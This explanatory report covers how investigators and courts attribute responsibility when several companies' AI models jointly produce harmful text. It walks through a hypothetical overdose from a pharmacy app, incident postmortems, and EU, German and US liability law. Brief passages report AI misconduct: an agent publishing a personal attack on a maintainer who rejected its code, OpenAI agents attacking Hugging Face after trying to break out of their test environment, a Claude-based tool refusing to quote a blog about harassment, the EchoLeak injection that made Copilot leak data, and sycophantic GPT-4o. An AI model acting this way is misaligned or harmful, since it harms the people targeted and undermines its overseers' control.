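Du and Chen also tested their method on a team of language models that solve school maths problems. One model plans, three solve the problem, one combines the solutions and one checks the result. They measured how far each method's division of responsibility was from the correct one, where 0 is a perfect score. A language model used as a judge scored 0.589 and Shapley values scored 0.223. Their own method scored 0.159, even without access to the correct answers to the problems.

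That comparison favours Du and Chen's method, because they defined the correct division using Chockler and Halpern's degrees and the duties they had registered. Shapley values measure something different and ignore duties. Even so, Shapley values came closer to this standard than Du and Chen's method did when the team used the smallest of the three models tested. A more informative result is that in 95% to 98% of the failures, the model that combined the solutions was a cause along with a model that had made the original error. A method that identifies only one responsible model would have missed the other in almost every failure.

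Other recent work extends these measures to larger or less predictable systems. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) estimates Shapley values for thousands of agents' actions by sampling some of the possible orders. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) develops a formal logic for degrees of responsibility when outcomes depend on chance. Neither paper deals with a harmful text that several vendors' models wrote together, and no published study seems to have calculated shares of responsibility for such a text.

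*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the closest experiment. The researchers simulated 200 pairs of online discussions. Within each pair, the only difference they introduced was whether the first agent to reply was hostile or constructive. They then measured how toxic the other agents' messages became. This applies counterfactual replay to harmful text, but they swapped only one agent and did not try to divide responsibility for the harm. The agents in the main experiment also all used the same model, GPT-4o mini.

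In some discussions, later agents read only a summary of what had come before. A standard toxicity detector rated summaries of the hostile discussions as safe, yet agents that read them still wrote more toxic replies than agents that read summaries of the neutral discussions. This matters for anyone planning a replay of the pharmacy app, because an investigator who checked only the text at each handover in these discussions could have cleared the first agent. Its effect became visible only when Wang and colleagues replaced it and compared the final messages.

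## Investigating and reporting an incident across companies

A replay needs saved drafts, settings and old model versions, and in the pharmacy case no single company has all of them. If the patient's family calls the pharmacy company two days after the overdose, the company's actions that afternoon will largely determine how much evidence survives.

Complaints like this often reveal incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents before any automated monitor did.

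### Stopping the harm and saving the evidence

The company should first keep other patients from getting the same answer. It runs the orchestrator, so it can make the app refuse all questions about doses without waiting for a vendor. It also holds the log, which it should search for anyone else who was told to take eight tablets. When this step fails, the usual cause is delay or a block that is too narrow, such as a rule that stops "eight tablets" but not "8 tablets".

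Next, the company preserves the evidence. It can copy its own log, settings and instructions, but X, Y and Z hold their own records and the model versions that ran that day. The company should ask all three in writing, on the same day, to keep both, because vendors may delete records quickly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers had agreements under which it kept nothing.

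A company can lose records even when it investigates its own systems. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI failed to preserve about 10% of the agents' activity logs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

The company then establishes what the patient read. Its log contains the text it sent, and the patient's phone may still show the text as it appeared. These can differ if the app cut off a line or displayed an older answer. Investigators make mistakes when they rely on someone's memory of the answer or on a new answer to the same question.

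### Rebuilding the timeline and asking the vendors

The timeline should include the three calls that produced the answer and every change to a model, setting or instruction in the preceding weeks, even changes that nobody thought relevant, since those are most often left out. The pharmacy company knows when it changed its own instructions, but only X knows when it last updated its model or moved it to other servers. The companies' clocks may differ by a few seconds, so the investigator should match records by their identifiers.

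Ezell and colleagues provide a useful list for the requests to vendors, distinguishing what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep for investigators who ask.

| Information | In the report | Kept and shared on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with times and anonymised user identifiers |
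| The system | Exact model and system versions, public documentation, temperature and random seeds | Training and testing documents, a log of changes for each version |
| Tools, such as a web browser or a database | Name, version and what the tool can do | What the model asked the tool to do, what came back, and any errors |

In serious cases, they also want investigators to have secure access to the same model version to reconstruct the incident. They suggest that companies keep complete logs for a default period, extend it when an investigation begins, and set a longer period from the start where mistakes could be severe. The longer period would clearly suit advice on medicines, for example.

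Vendors have little reason to share all this with a customer who may be about to blame them. The Hugging Face case shows how narrow access can be even for respected outside investigators. According to Fortune, OpenAI gave the research groups METR and Redwood six days on site and limited their investigation to the attack, excluding the agents' earlier attempts to break out of their test environment. It also didn't give them access to the internal model that was largely responsible. A small pharmacy company would probably get less, unless its contracts already entitled it to more.

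### Forming rival explanations

Ezell and colleagues also sort the causes of AI incidents into three groups, which investigators can use to list possible causes. They borrow from aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain that may begin in the organisation's own practices.

System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, training methods, standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code around the model. Contextual factors, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or false information in the input, are specific to a particular use. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the system handled its input. It may have overlooked or misunderstood something, chosen a bad course of action or carried out a good one badly. The term "cognitive error" doesn't imply that a model thinks as a person does.

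In the pharmacy case, the order to write one sentence and the missing label check are system factors. The patient's other medicine is part of the context. X's wrong number and Y's choice of which sentence to drop could both be cognitive errors.

The categories are harder to apply when several companies are involved. X's draft is the output of X's system, but it is also part of the input to Y's model, which makes it context. Each vendor could describe its own part as sound and everything it received as bad context. Ezell and colleagues accept that the categories overlap and advise choosing the one that best helps to identify a remedy. An investigator can also avoid the problem by treating the whole app as the system and asking vendors for evidence about their parts of it.

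The framework can suggest explanations for an incident but can't show which is correct. Ezell and colleagues applied it to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email with hidden instructions extract private data. They could suggest causes in all three groups from public information. Investigators would have needed Copilot's logs, its reasoning and the documents describing its defences to establish how it came to follow the instructions, and none of these were public.

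### Where companies have found the cause

Published investigations by AI companies suggest which explanations to check early. In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes this to three infrastructure bugs. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The second was a server misconfiguration that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. This bug could remove the most probable next token from consideration.

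A bug like the third one could explain the overdose. X's model might have given "four" the highest probability, and the server might have dropped it and written "eight" instead. X would still be the source of the error, but retraining the model wouldn't fix it. If X had repaired the bug before the investigation, reruns would give "four", which might wrongly suggest that another company had changed the number.

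Anthropic also offers Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and the bugs affected these services differently. So an investigator needs to know which service and which servers handled a request, as well as the model version.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a second investigation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Claude Code is its programming tool. This time Anthropic found three changes to its products:

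| Change | Live in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the answers less intelligent |
| Software meant to delete old reasoning once, after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug deleted it at every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more | April 16 to April 20 | With other instructions, it lowered the quality of the code |

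The changes affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like one broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The deletion bug had passed human and automated reviews, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the bug's cause, even though it controlled the model, the servers and the product.

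The word limit resembles the pharmacy company's order to write one sentence. Anthropic had tested the limit for several weeks without seeing any harm. Its engineers found the effect later by removing lines from the instructions one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

The third investigation concerned xAI's chatbot Grok, which posted antisemitic remarks on X in July 2025 and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that an update on the night of July 7 had unexpectedly added outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours. The instructions led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones. xAI blamed the instructions, not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's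 "horrific behavior"*.

xAI's owner, Elon Musk, gave a different explanation. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*, Musk described spending hours trying to solve the problem with instructions, but found "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded that Grok's training and instructions had both probably played a part. The two explanations are compatible, since an instruction can bring out a tendency that training put there. Giving the same instructions to another company's model would help to show how much of the behaviour was peculiar to Grok.

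The three investigations reported seven causes in total: one in routing, two in serving, two in instructions, one in a default setting and one in the software that managed the conversation. None was in the model itself, though Musk's post casts doubt on that for Grok.

This is too small and selective a sample to conclude that models are rarely at fault. The companies investigated themselves and chose what to publish. They were also explaining sudden changes, where it is natural to suspect a recent update. If X's model had learned the wrong dose in training, it would have given that dose from the first day, with no sudden decline to investigate. But training can also cause a sudden change. Ezell and colleagues describe an update in April 2025 that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that this came from a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial.

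### Two cases with models from several companies

Vendors do not appear to have pooled their records in any public investigation of a harmful text. The two closest cases, both from February 2026, relied on what the people involved could find or were willing to disclose.

An AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack of about 1,100 words on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of a widely used programming library who had rejected the agent's code. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and said the agent had switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything it did. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated the odds of three explanations.

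| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without the operator's direction | 75% | It researched and wrote too fast for a person, and its personality file told it to "call things out" |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could have sent it messages, and waited six days to come forward |
| A person wrote the text or prompted a chatbot for it | 5% | Nothing like this had happened before, and people are known to pose as AI agents |

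Shambaugh, with help from a reader, worked out the timeline from public records on GitHub, where the agent submitted its code. The records show activity at regular intervals, day and night, over 59 hours, with the attack published eight hours in. Punctuation provided further evidence, since the agent's posts had straight apostrophes and the operator's post had curly ones, which suggests that the operator wrote it in a word processor.

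Shambaugh's method of listing the possible explanations and the evidence for each is a good example for an investigator with little evidence. However, the odds are personal judgments, and none of the three explanations identifies which provider's model wrote the attack. There were no activity logs beyond those on GitHub, and each provider could at most have had a record of its own model's calls.

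The second case arose from the first. A reporter at the news site Ars Technica was writing about the attack and used an AI tool based on Claude Code to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog. The tool refused because the post described harassment. The reporter pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and ended up with a paraphrase. The reporter, who was ill and in a hurry, put the paraphrase into the article as Shambaugh's words without checking, according to the statement in Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled*. Ars Technica withdrew the article and dismissed the reporter.

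ChatGPT wrote the false quotations, but the reporter would not have opened ChatGPT if Claude had not refused. The refusal was therefore a but-for cause of the text, although Claude wrote none of it. That doesn't make the refusal blameworthy, and the reporter accepted responsibility for failing to check. This account depends on the reporter's statement. An investigator with logs from both companies could have confirmed whether ChatGPT presented its paraphrase as a quotation.

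### Testing the explanations and correcting the fault

For the dosage answer, an investigator might begin with these explanations:

| Explanation | Expected finding | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| X's model has the wrong limit | The same version often writes "eight" when rerun | X |
| X's servers had a fault that day | Other customers' answers also went wrong, and reruns now give "four" | X or the cloud service that runs its model |
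| The app gave X a wrong document | "Eight" appears in X's input | Pharmacy company |
| A relay changed the draft | X's record of the draft differs from the pharmacy company's | Both companies |
| The one-sentence order removed the warning | Y keeps the warning without the order | Pharmacy company, with access to Y's model |

More than one explanation can be true. The one in the last row could explain the missing warning but not the number, so confirming it would not clear X. It makes sense to start with the third row because the pharmacy company can check it within minutes without asking anyone.

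Tests often fail to reproduce an incident because the investigator runs something slightly different from what the user had. Reruns should go through the same service, with the same settings and instructions. If a vendor has already withdrawn or repaired the version the user had, the investigator may have to leave two explanations open.

Until X corrects its model, the pharmacy company can work around the error, for example by comparing every number with the label. This workaround can easily become permanent once the complaints stop. *AIR* (2026), a test of automatic incident response for AI agents, therefore measures separately whether a system recovers from an incident and whether it prevents it from happening again.

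Corrections can also cause new faults. Anthropic had added its word limit to correct a model that wrote too much. After any repair, the pharmacy company should repeat its tests on the whole app before allowing questions about doses again. It should also keep a copy of the unrepaired system. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to tell the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and might affect a later evaluation of the causes.

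### Reporting the incident

The pharmacy company should tell all three vendors what it has found, partly because X's other customers may be giving out the same dose. Whether anyone must also tell a public authority depends on the law. These are the main duties under the three AI laws:

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No practical effect yet for most systems |
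| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, which train the largest models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

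Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A serious overdose fits this definition. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the definition covers only harm that has happened, so a wrong dose that Z's filter blocked would not count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts near misses.

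Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the pharmacy company would normally count as the provider of its app. The amendment that postponed the Act's logging duties covers chapter III, sections 1 to 3, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections include the rules that define high-risk systems, so although Article 73 is in another chapter, its reporting duty probably has no practical effect until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act. Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them later, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. If the app is a medical device, the EU's medical device rules cover most injuries and have their own deadlines.

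X may already have a duty to report. If its drafting model is among the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires X to report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But X can't report an overdose it doesn't know about, so in practice the duty depends on the pharmacy company passing on the complaint.

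California's law covers much less harmful text. Its "critical safety incidents" are:

- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

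An ordinary wrong dose is none of these, even if the patient dies. Grok's posts and the attack on Shambaugh don't qualify either, on the facts known so far. New York adopted California's definition after dropping an earlier version that required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Most harmful text therefore doesn't have to be reported under any of these laws.

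An investigator of jointly generated text most needs to know which models were involved and who provided them, but the forms have no fields for this either. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft of the form for Article 73, has one space each for the system's name, model and software version, but none for component models or their providers. The pharmacy company could list X, Y and Z under "Nature of incident", which has space for a free description of what went wrong and the likely cause, but it could also complete the form without mentioning any of them.

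The reporting framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes a question about whether an incident involved several interacting systems. Sidhu and colleagues say that how a report should describe each system's contribution is still an open question. The OECD's record *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) shows that naming the systems is feasible, because it lists both ChatGPT and the tool based on Claude Code.

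Companies may still hesitate to write a full report. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect companies' lawyers to discourage candour because frank documents can become evidence in court. The Commission tries to reduce this fear by stating on its draft form that submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. The pharmacy company can also send the report in stages, giving the established facts first and leaving the cause for the final version.

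## Establishing who is legally liable to the injured person

To get compensation, which an incident report doesn't provide, the patient has to show that at least one of the four companies is liable, meaning that the law obliges it to pay for the injury. The patient doesn't have to identify which company is most to blame, and often doesn't need to know which model wrote the answer.

### What the patient has to prove

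The patient has two main routes to compensation for a physical injury. In a negligence claim, the patient must show that a company had a duty to take care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused damage. In a product liability claim, the patient must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

Damage is usually easy to prove, because hospital records document the overdose. The pharmacy company plainly owed patients a duty of care, because it invited them to ask about medicines. Duty is harder to prove against Y and Z, which never dealt with the patient and may not have known that their models were handling doses. Carelessness can also be hard to prove. If X's model gives a wrong dose once in 10,000 answers, X may have tested it as well as anyone could expect.

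Causation is hardest to prove when the company has lost its log. American courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. In the earlier example with two drafting models, a style match left a 40% chance that X had written the answer and a 60% chance that W had. The claim against X would fail, and the claim against W might succeed, although many courts are reluctant to hold anyone liable on statistics alone. With three equally likely authors, the patient could not prove a case against any of them, even though one of them certainly wrote the text.

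Different rules apply if the harm is to someone's reputation. Suppose the app falsely tells a patient that a named doctor lost their licence for fraud. The doctor's claim would rest on defamation law or, in Germany, on personality rights. The court would then have to decide whose statement it was, which matters much less in the overdose case.

### The EU's product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they weren't careless. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, still covers older products.

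If the pharmacy company launched its app in autumn 2026, the old rules would therefore apply to the overdose. A later update could bring the app under the new rules if it amounts to a "substantial modification". Where safety law sets no other threshold, Article 4 defines this as a change in a product's performance, purpose or type that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment and that increases or alters the danger. Switching to another drafting model might qualify. For simplicity, suppose the company launches the app in January 2027.

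Article 4 lists software as a product, and recital 13, part of the directive's explanatory introduction, treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. But the recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. All four companies could therefore argue that the patient was harmed by wrong information rather than faulty software.

They could cite a 2021 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about the Austrian newspaper Krone. Its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of the correct two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that, under the old directive, the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product.

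The patient could reply that the newspaper only published a columnist's advice, whereas the app generated the advice by running. Recital 13 says that software can cause damage "through its execution", and recital 32 keeps manufacturers liable if they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The patient's reading seems better, because the other reading would exclude most of the harm a chatbot can do. But the directive is too new for any court to have settled the question.

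If the app counts as a product, showing that it was defective should be fairly easy. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and patients can expect an app from a pharmacy not to double the maximum dose. X could point out that its draft told the patient to ask a pharmacist, but Recital 31 weakens that defence because a warning does not by itself make an otherwise defective product safe.

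### Which of the four companies would be liable

Article 8 makes the manufacturer of the finished product liable, including for defective components that it integrated or allowed others to integrate. The manufacturer of such a component is also liable if the component made the product defective. Components can be intangible, so they can include models that the app reaches over the internet.

| Company | Basis for a claim | Best defence, apart from the exclusion of information |
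|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy company | It made the app and is liable for its components | Hardly any |
| X | Its model supplied the wrong number | It sold a general writing model, not a source of doses |
| Y | Its model deleted the warning | The pharmacy company's design caused the deletion |
| Z | Its filter approved a dangerous dose | It sold a filter for abusive content only |

Y's defence is Article 11(1)(f), which protects a component manufacturer if the defect is due to the finished product's design or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. The order to write one sentence went to Y's model, so Y might struggle to argue that it was an instruction to Y as a company. That shouldn't matter, because the order was also part of the app's design. Y would still have to prove that the order, and not a weakness in its model, led to the deletion, and the replay without the order would be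 useful evidence.

Z's liability again depends on what it sold. Article 7 takes account of whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, and recital 33 gives the example of a smoke alarm. A dosage filter that approves "eight tablets" resembles an alarm that stays silent during a fire, but an abuse filter that approves the same sentence has not failed, because it isn't meant to catch dosage errors.

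Other defences are less promising. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product's launch. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates. Control includes consenting to another company's updates, so if the pharmacy company chose a model name that always points to X's latest version, it would probably remain liable for a bad update. Companies can also escape liability if scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but this would be hard to argue about a language model stating a wrong number.

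If X's model is free, open-source software that its developers released outside any business, the directive doesn't apply to them. The patient can still claim against the pharmacy company, which built the model into a commercial product.

Under Article 12, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can recover the full amount from any one of them. The companies can then work out among themselves how much each should contribute. X's 43% causal share from the earlier calculation would not limit what the patient could recover from X.

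Under Article 13, an outsider's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. If a hacker exploited a weakness in the app to change "four" to "eight", the patient's compensation would not be reduced. The patient's own fault can reduce it, for example if the patient noticed the limit of four on the packet and ignored it. Terms of use that disclaim liability for wrong answers would not protect any of the companies, because Article 15 forbids using such terms to limit liability to an injured person.

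### Evidence and presumptions

Article 9 of the European Union's adopted directive, *liability for defective products* (2024), lets a patient who shows that a claim is plausible ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The evidence can include documents that the defendant must compile for the case. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for instance by letting only a few people see X's hidden instructions.

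Recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so if the patient sues only the pharmacy company, Article 9 doesn't give the patient access to records that only X has. Suing X as well can be worthwhile for that reason alone, even if the pharmacy company has enough money to pay.

The patient normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Article 10 provides several presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut:

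| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
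| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the patient shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption seems designed with AI in mind, and recital 48 includes machine learning among its examples. The patient doesn't have to explain how the system works, or even why its characteristics make the case hard to prove. The patient may not need this presumption against the pharmacy company, because the wrong answer on the phone shows what the app did, whichever model wrote it. The presumption is more useful against X, but if the log is missing, the patient would still need some evidence that X's model was a likely source of the number.

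Under Article 16, the patient has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the company they are suing. A patient who learns of X's role only when the pharmacy company discloses its log may therefore have longer to sue X. In most cases, however, Article 17 ends all claims ten years after the product's launch.

### What the AI Act adds

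Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a company takes on the provider's regulatory duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then give that company information and technical access, unless it had ruled out such a change of purpose. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must also agree in writing on the help they will give. The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties along with the other rules for high-risk systems.

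Providers of general-purpose models already have a separate duty under Article 53 to document their models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. If X's documentation warned against using its model for doses and the pharmacy company used it for doses anyway, the warning would help X defend itself.

The Act doesn't entitle the patient to compensation. It mainly helps an injured person through the product liability rules, because a court can presume that a product is defective if it doesn't meet one of the Act's safety requirements. Recital 46 of the Product Liability Directive applies this presumption to products that lack legally required logging.

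In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so that October. The withdrawal matters little for the overdose but more for the doctor in the fraud example, who has to rely on national law because the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover damage to reputation.

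### False statements: the Munich and Hamm rulings

German courts have begun to decide who is responsible for what an AI system writes about people and businesses. In January 2026, a Google search for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced an AI overview, the summary above the search results. The overview began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of subscription traps and frequent name changes. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

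On May 28, Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains the distinction the court relied on. German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to a harmful statement, so it has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court held Google directly responsible because it considered the overview Google's own statement.

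The court gave three main reasons. The overview answered the question in its own words and structure. It made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. And if Google were not responsible, the publisher would have had nobody to sue over those claims, because the websites had never made them.

Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that readers' ability to check a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it. It compared users who read only the overview to people who read only a newspaper's front page. Google could also have checked the overview against its sources, but didn't, even after the publisher complained.

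This was a preliminary injunction. It required no proof of fault and awarded no damages, and the publisher and its subsidiary lost two of their claims, as PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

The ruling does not settle whether a deployer is liable when it publishes text from other companies' models. The court held Google responsible partly because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, but the pharmacy company can't change X's model. The argument that the victim would have nobody else to sue is also weaker here, since X is another possible defendant.

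But another part of the court's reasoning does fit the pharmacy company. The court asked whether a reasonable user would think the company had taken responsibility for the content. Someone who reads an answer in a pharmacy's app would probably think so, especially if the app doesn't mention X. A deployer that presents a complete report as the work of another company's model would have a better argument that it hasn't adopted the content, because the court also cited a warning against assuming too readily that a company has adopted someone else's content.

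A ruling from Hamm, two weeks earlier, is closer to the pharmacy case. A chatbot on a cosmetic clinic's website falsely described the clinic's two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, sued the clinic and published the judgment. According to the judgment, the clinic said that an outside firm had built and trained the chatbot using only accurate material from the clinic. The court still held the clinic responsible under unfair competition law, calling the chatbot a technical means that the clinic used to communicate with customers.

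The court inferred that the clinic controlled the chatbot from how easily the clinic had corrected the problem. After the complaint, the clinic had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally and added a filter for the word "specialist". The court held that the clinic could have done this before launch, particularly since health businesses must meet strict standards. The same reasoning would count against the pharmacy company, which can't retrain X's model but could have compared each dose with the label.

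DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) finds the Hamm ruling consistent with a Canadian decision from 2024. In that case, Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ruled for the passenger.

Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public now "owns what that system says". That is a reasonable prediction for companies doing business in Germany, but it goes further than the rulings so far. The Hamm court allowed an appeal against its judgment to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

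American law may give deployers more protection. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that comes from "another information content provider". A deployer could argue that X is that other provider, but the statute defines a content provider to include anyone responsible even in part for creating or developing the information. A company that writes the instructions and has a second model rewrite the draft probably fits that definition.

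Courts in the United States also seem to give more weight to warnings. In 2025, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. One reason was that ChatGPT had warned the user that its answers could be wrong, and the user, a journalist, had not believed the accusation. The Munich court gave little weight to a similar argument about what users know.

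### American law on the overdose

If the patient lives in the United States, state law determines most of the claim. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they consider AI socially useful. The patient would then have to prove negligence in testing, monitoring or safeguards. Anat Lior, also a law professor, notes that even if nobody can see inside a model, a court can sometimes infer fault from the event itself. If a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, the court may not need the car's data. A court might similarly infer fault if a pharmacy app doubles a maximum dose.

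California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to all four companies. The law doesn't create a new claim, and defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to someone else's fault. X, for example, can still blame the pharmacy company for not checking the label.

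The component parts doctrine limits claims against suppliers. Under the usual American rule, the seller of a component is liable only if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the seller took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. A seller is not liable merely for supplying a sound component to a company that uses it badly.

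X would argue that its model is a sound, general-purpose component, like steel that somebody else makes into an unsafe ladder. This argument would be strong if X sold only a general writing model, but weak if X had advertised a medical model or its engineers had helped design the app. Y has a better case under this rule, provided that its model handles warnings properly without the one-sentence order and that Y didn't help set up the app.

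### Google as a component supplier: *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known test of these rules for a chatbot is Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Her son Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. The founders had worked on the underlying technology at Google before they left to start Character Technologies.

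In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations. The same distinction would affect the overdose case, because a missing label check is clearly a matter of design, while the sentence about eight tablets looks more like expression.

The judge also allowed Garcia to go forward with the claim that Google was liable as a component maker. She had alleged that Google contributed technology and substantially helped integrate its models into Character.AI. The judge allowed a separate claim that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing.

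At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether Google was liable. The decision shows that a supplier of AI technology can face a product liability claim in the United States. It offers less guidance on an ordinary vendor such as X, which sells access to a model and may know nothing about the finished app.

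### When several companies are at fault, or nobody knows which one

If several careless companies cause a single injury that nobody can divide among them, the traditional American rule makes each liable for all of it. Many states have limited this rule. In a California negligence case, each defendant is generally liable for all the economic losses, such as hospital bills, but only for its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering.

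Suppose the patient has $100,000 in hospital bills and a jury awards another $200,000 for pain. If the jury assigns 43% of the fault to X, the patient can recover $100,000 plus 43% of $200,000 from X, or $186,000. The other $114,000 must come from the remaining defendants. The division of fault therefore affects how much the patient can collect from a single company under California law, but not under the EU directive.

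A different rule, called alternative liability, helps when the patient can't show which defendant caused the injury. In *Summers v. Tice*, which California's Supreme Court decided in 1948, two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man at about the same time. A pellet hit him in the eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The court required each hunter to prove that his shot had not caused the injury. Since neither could, both were liable.

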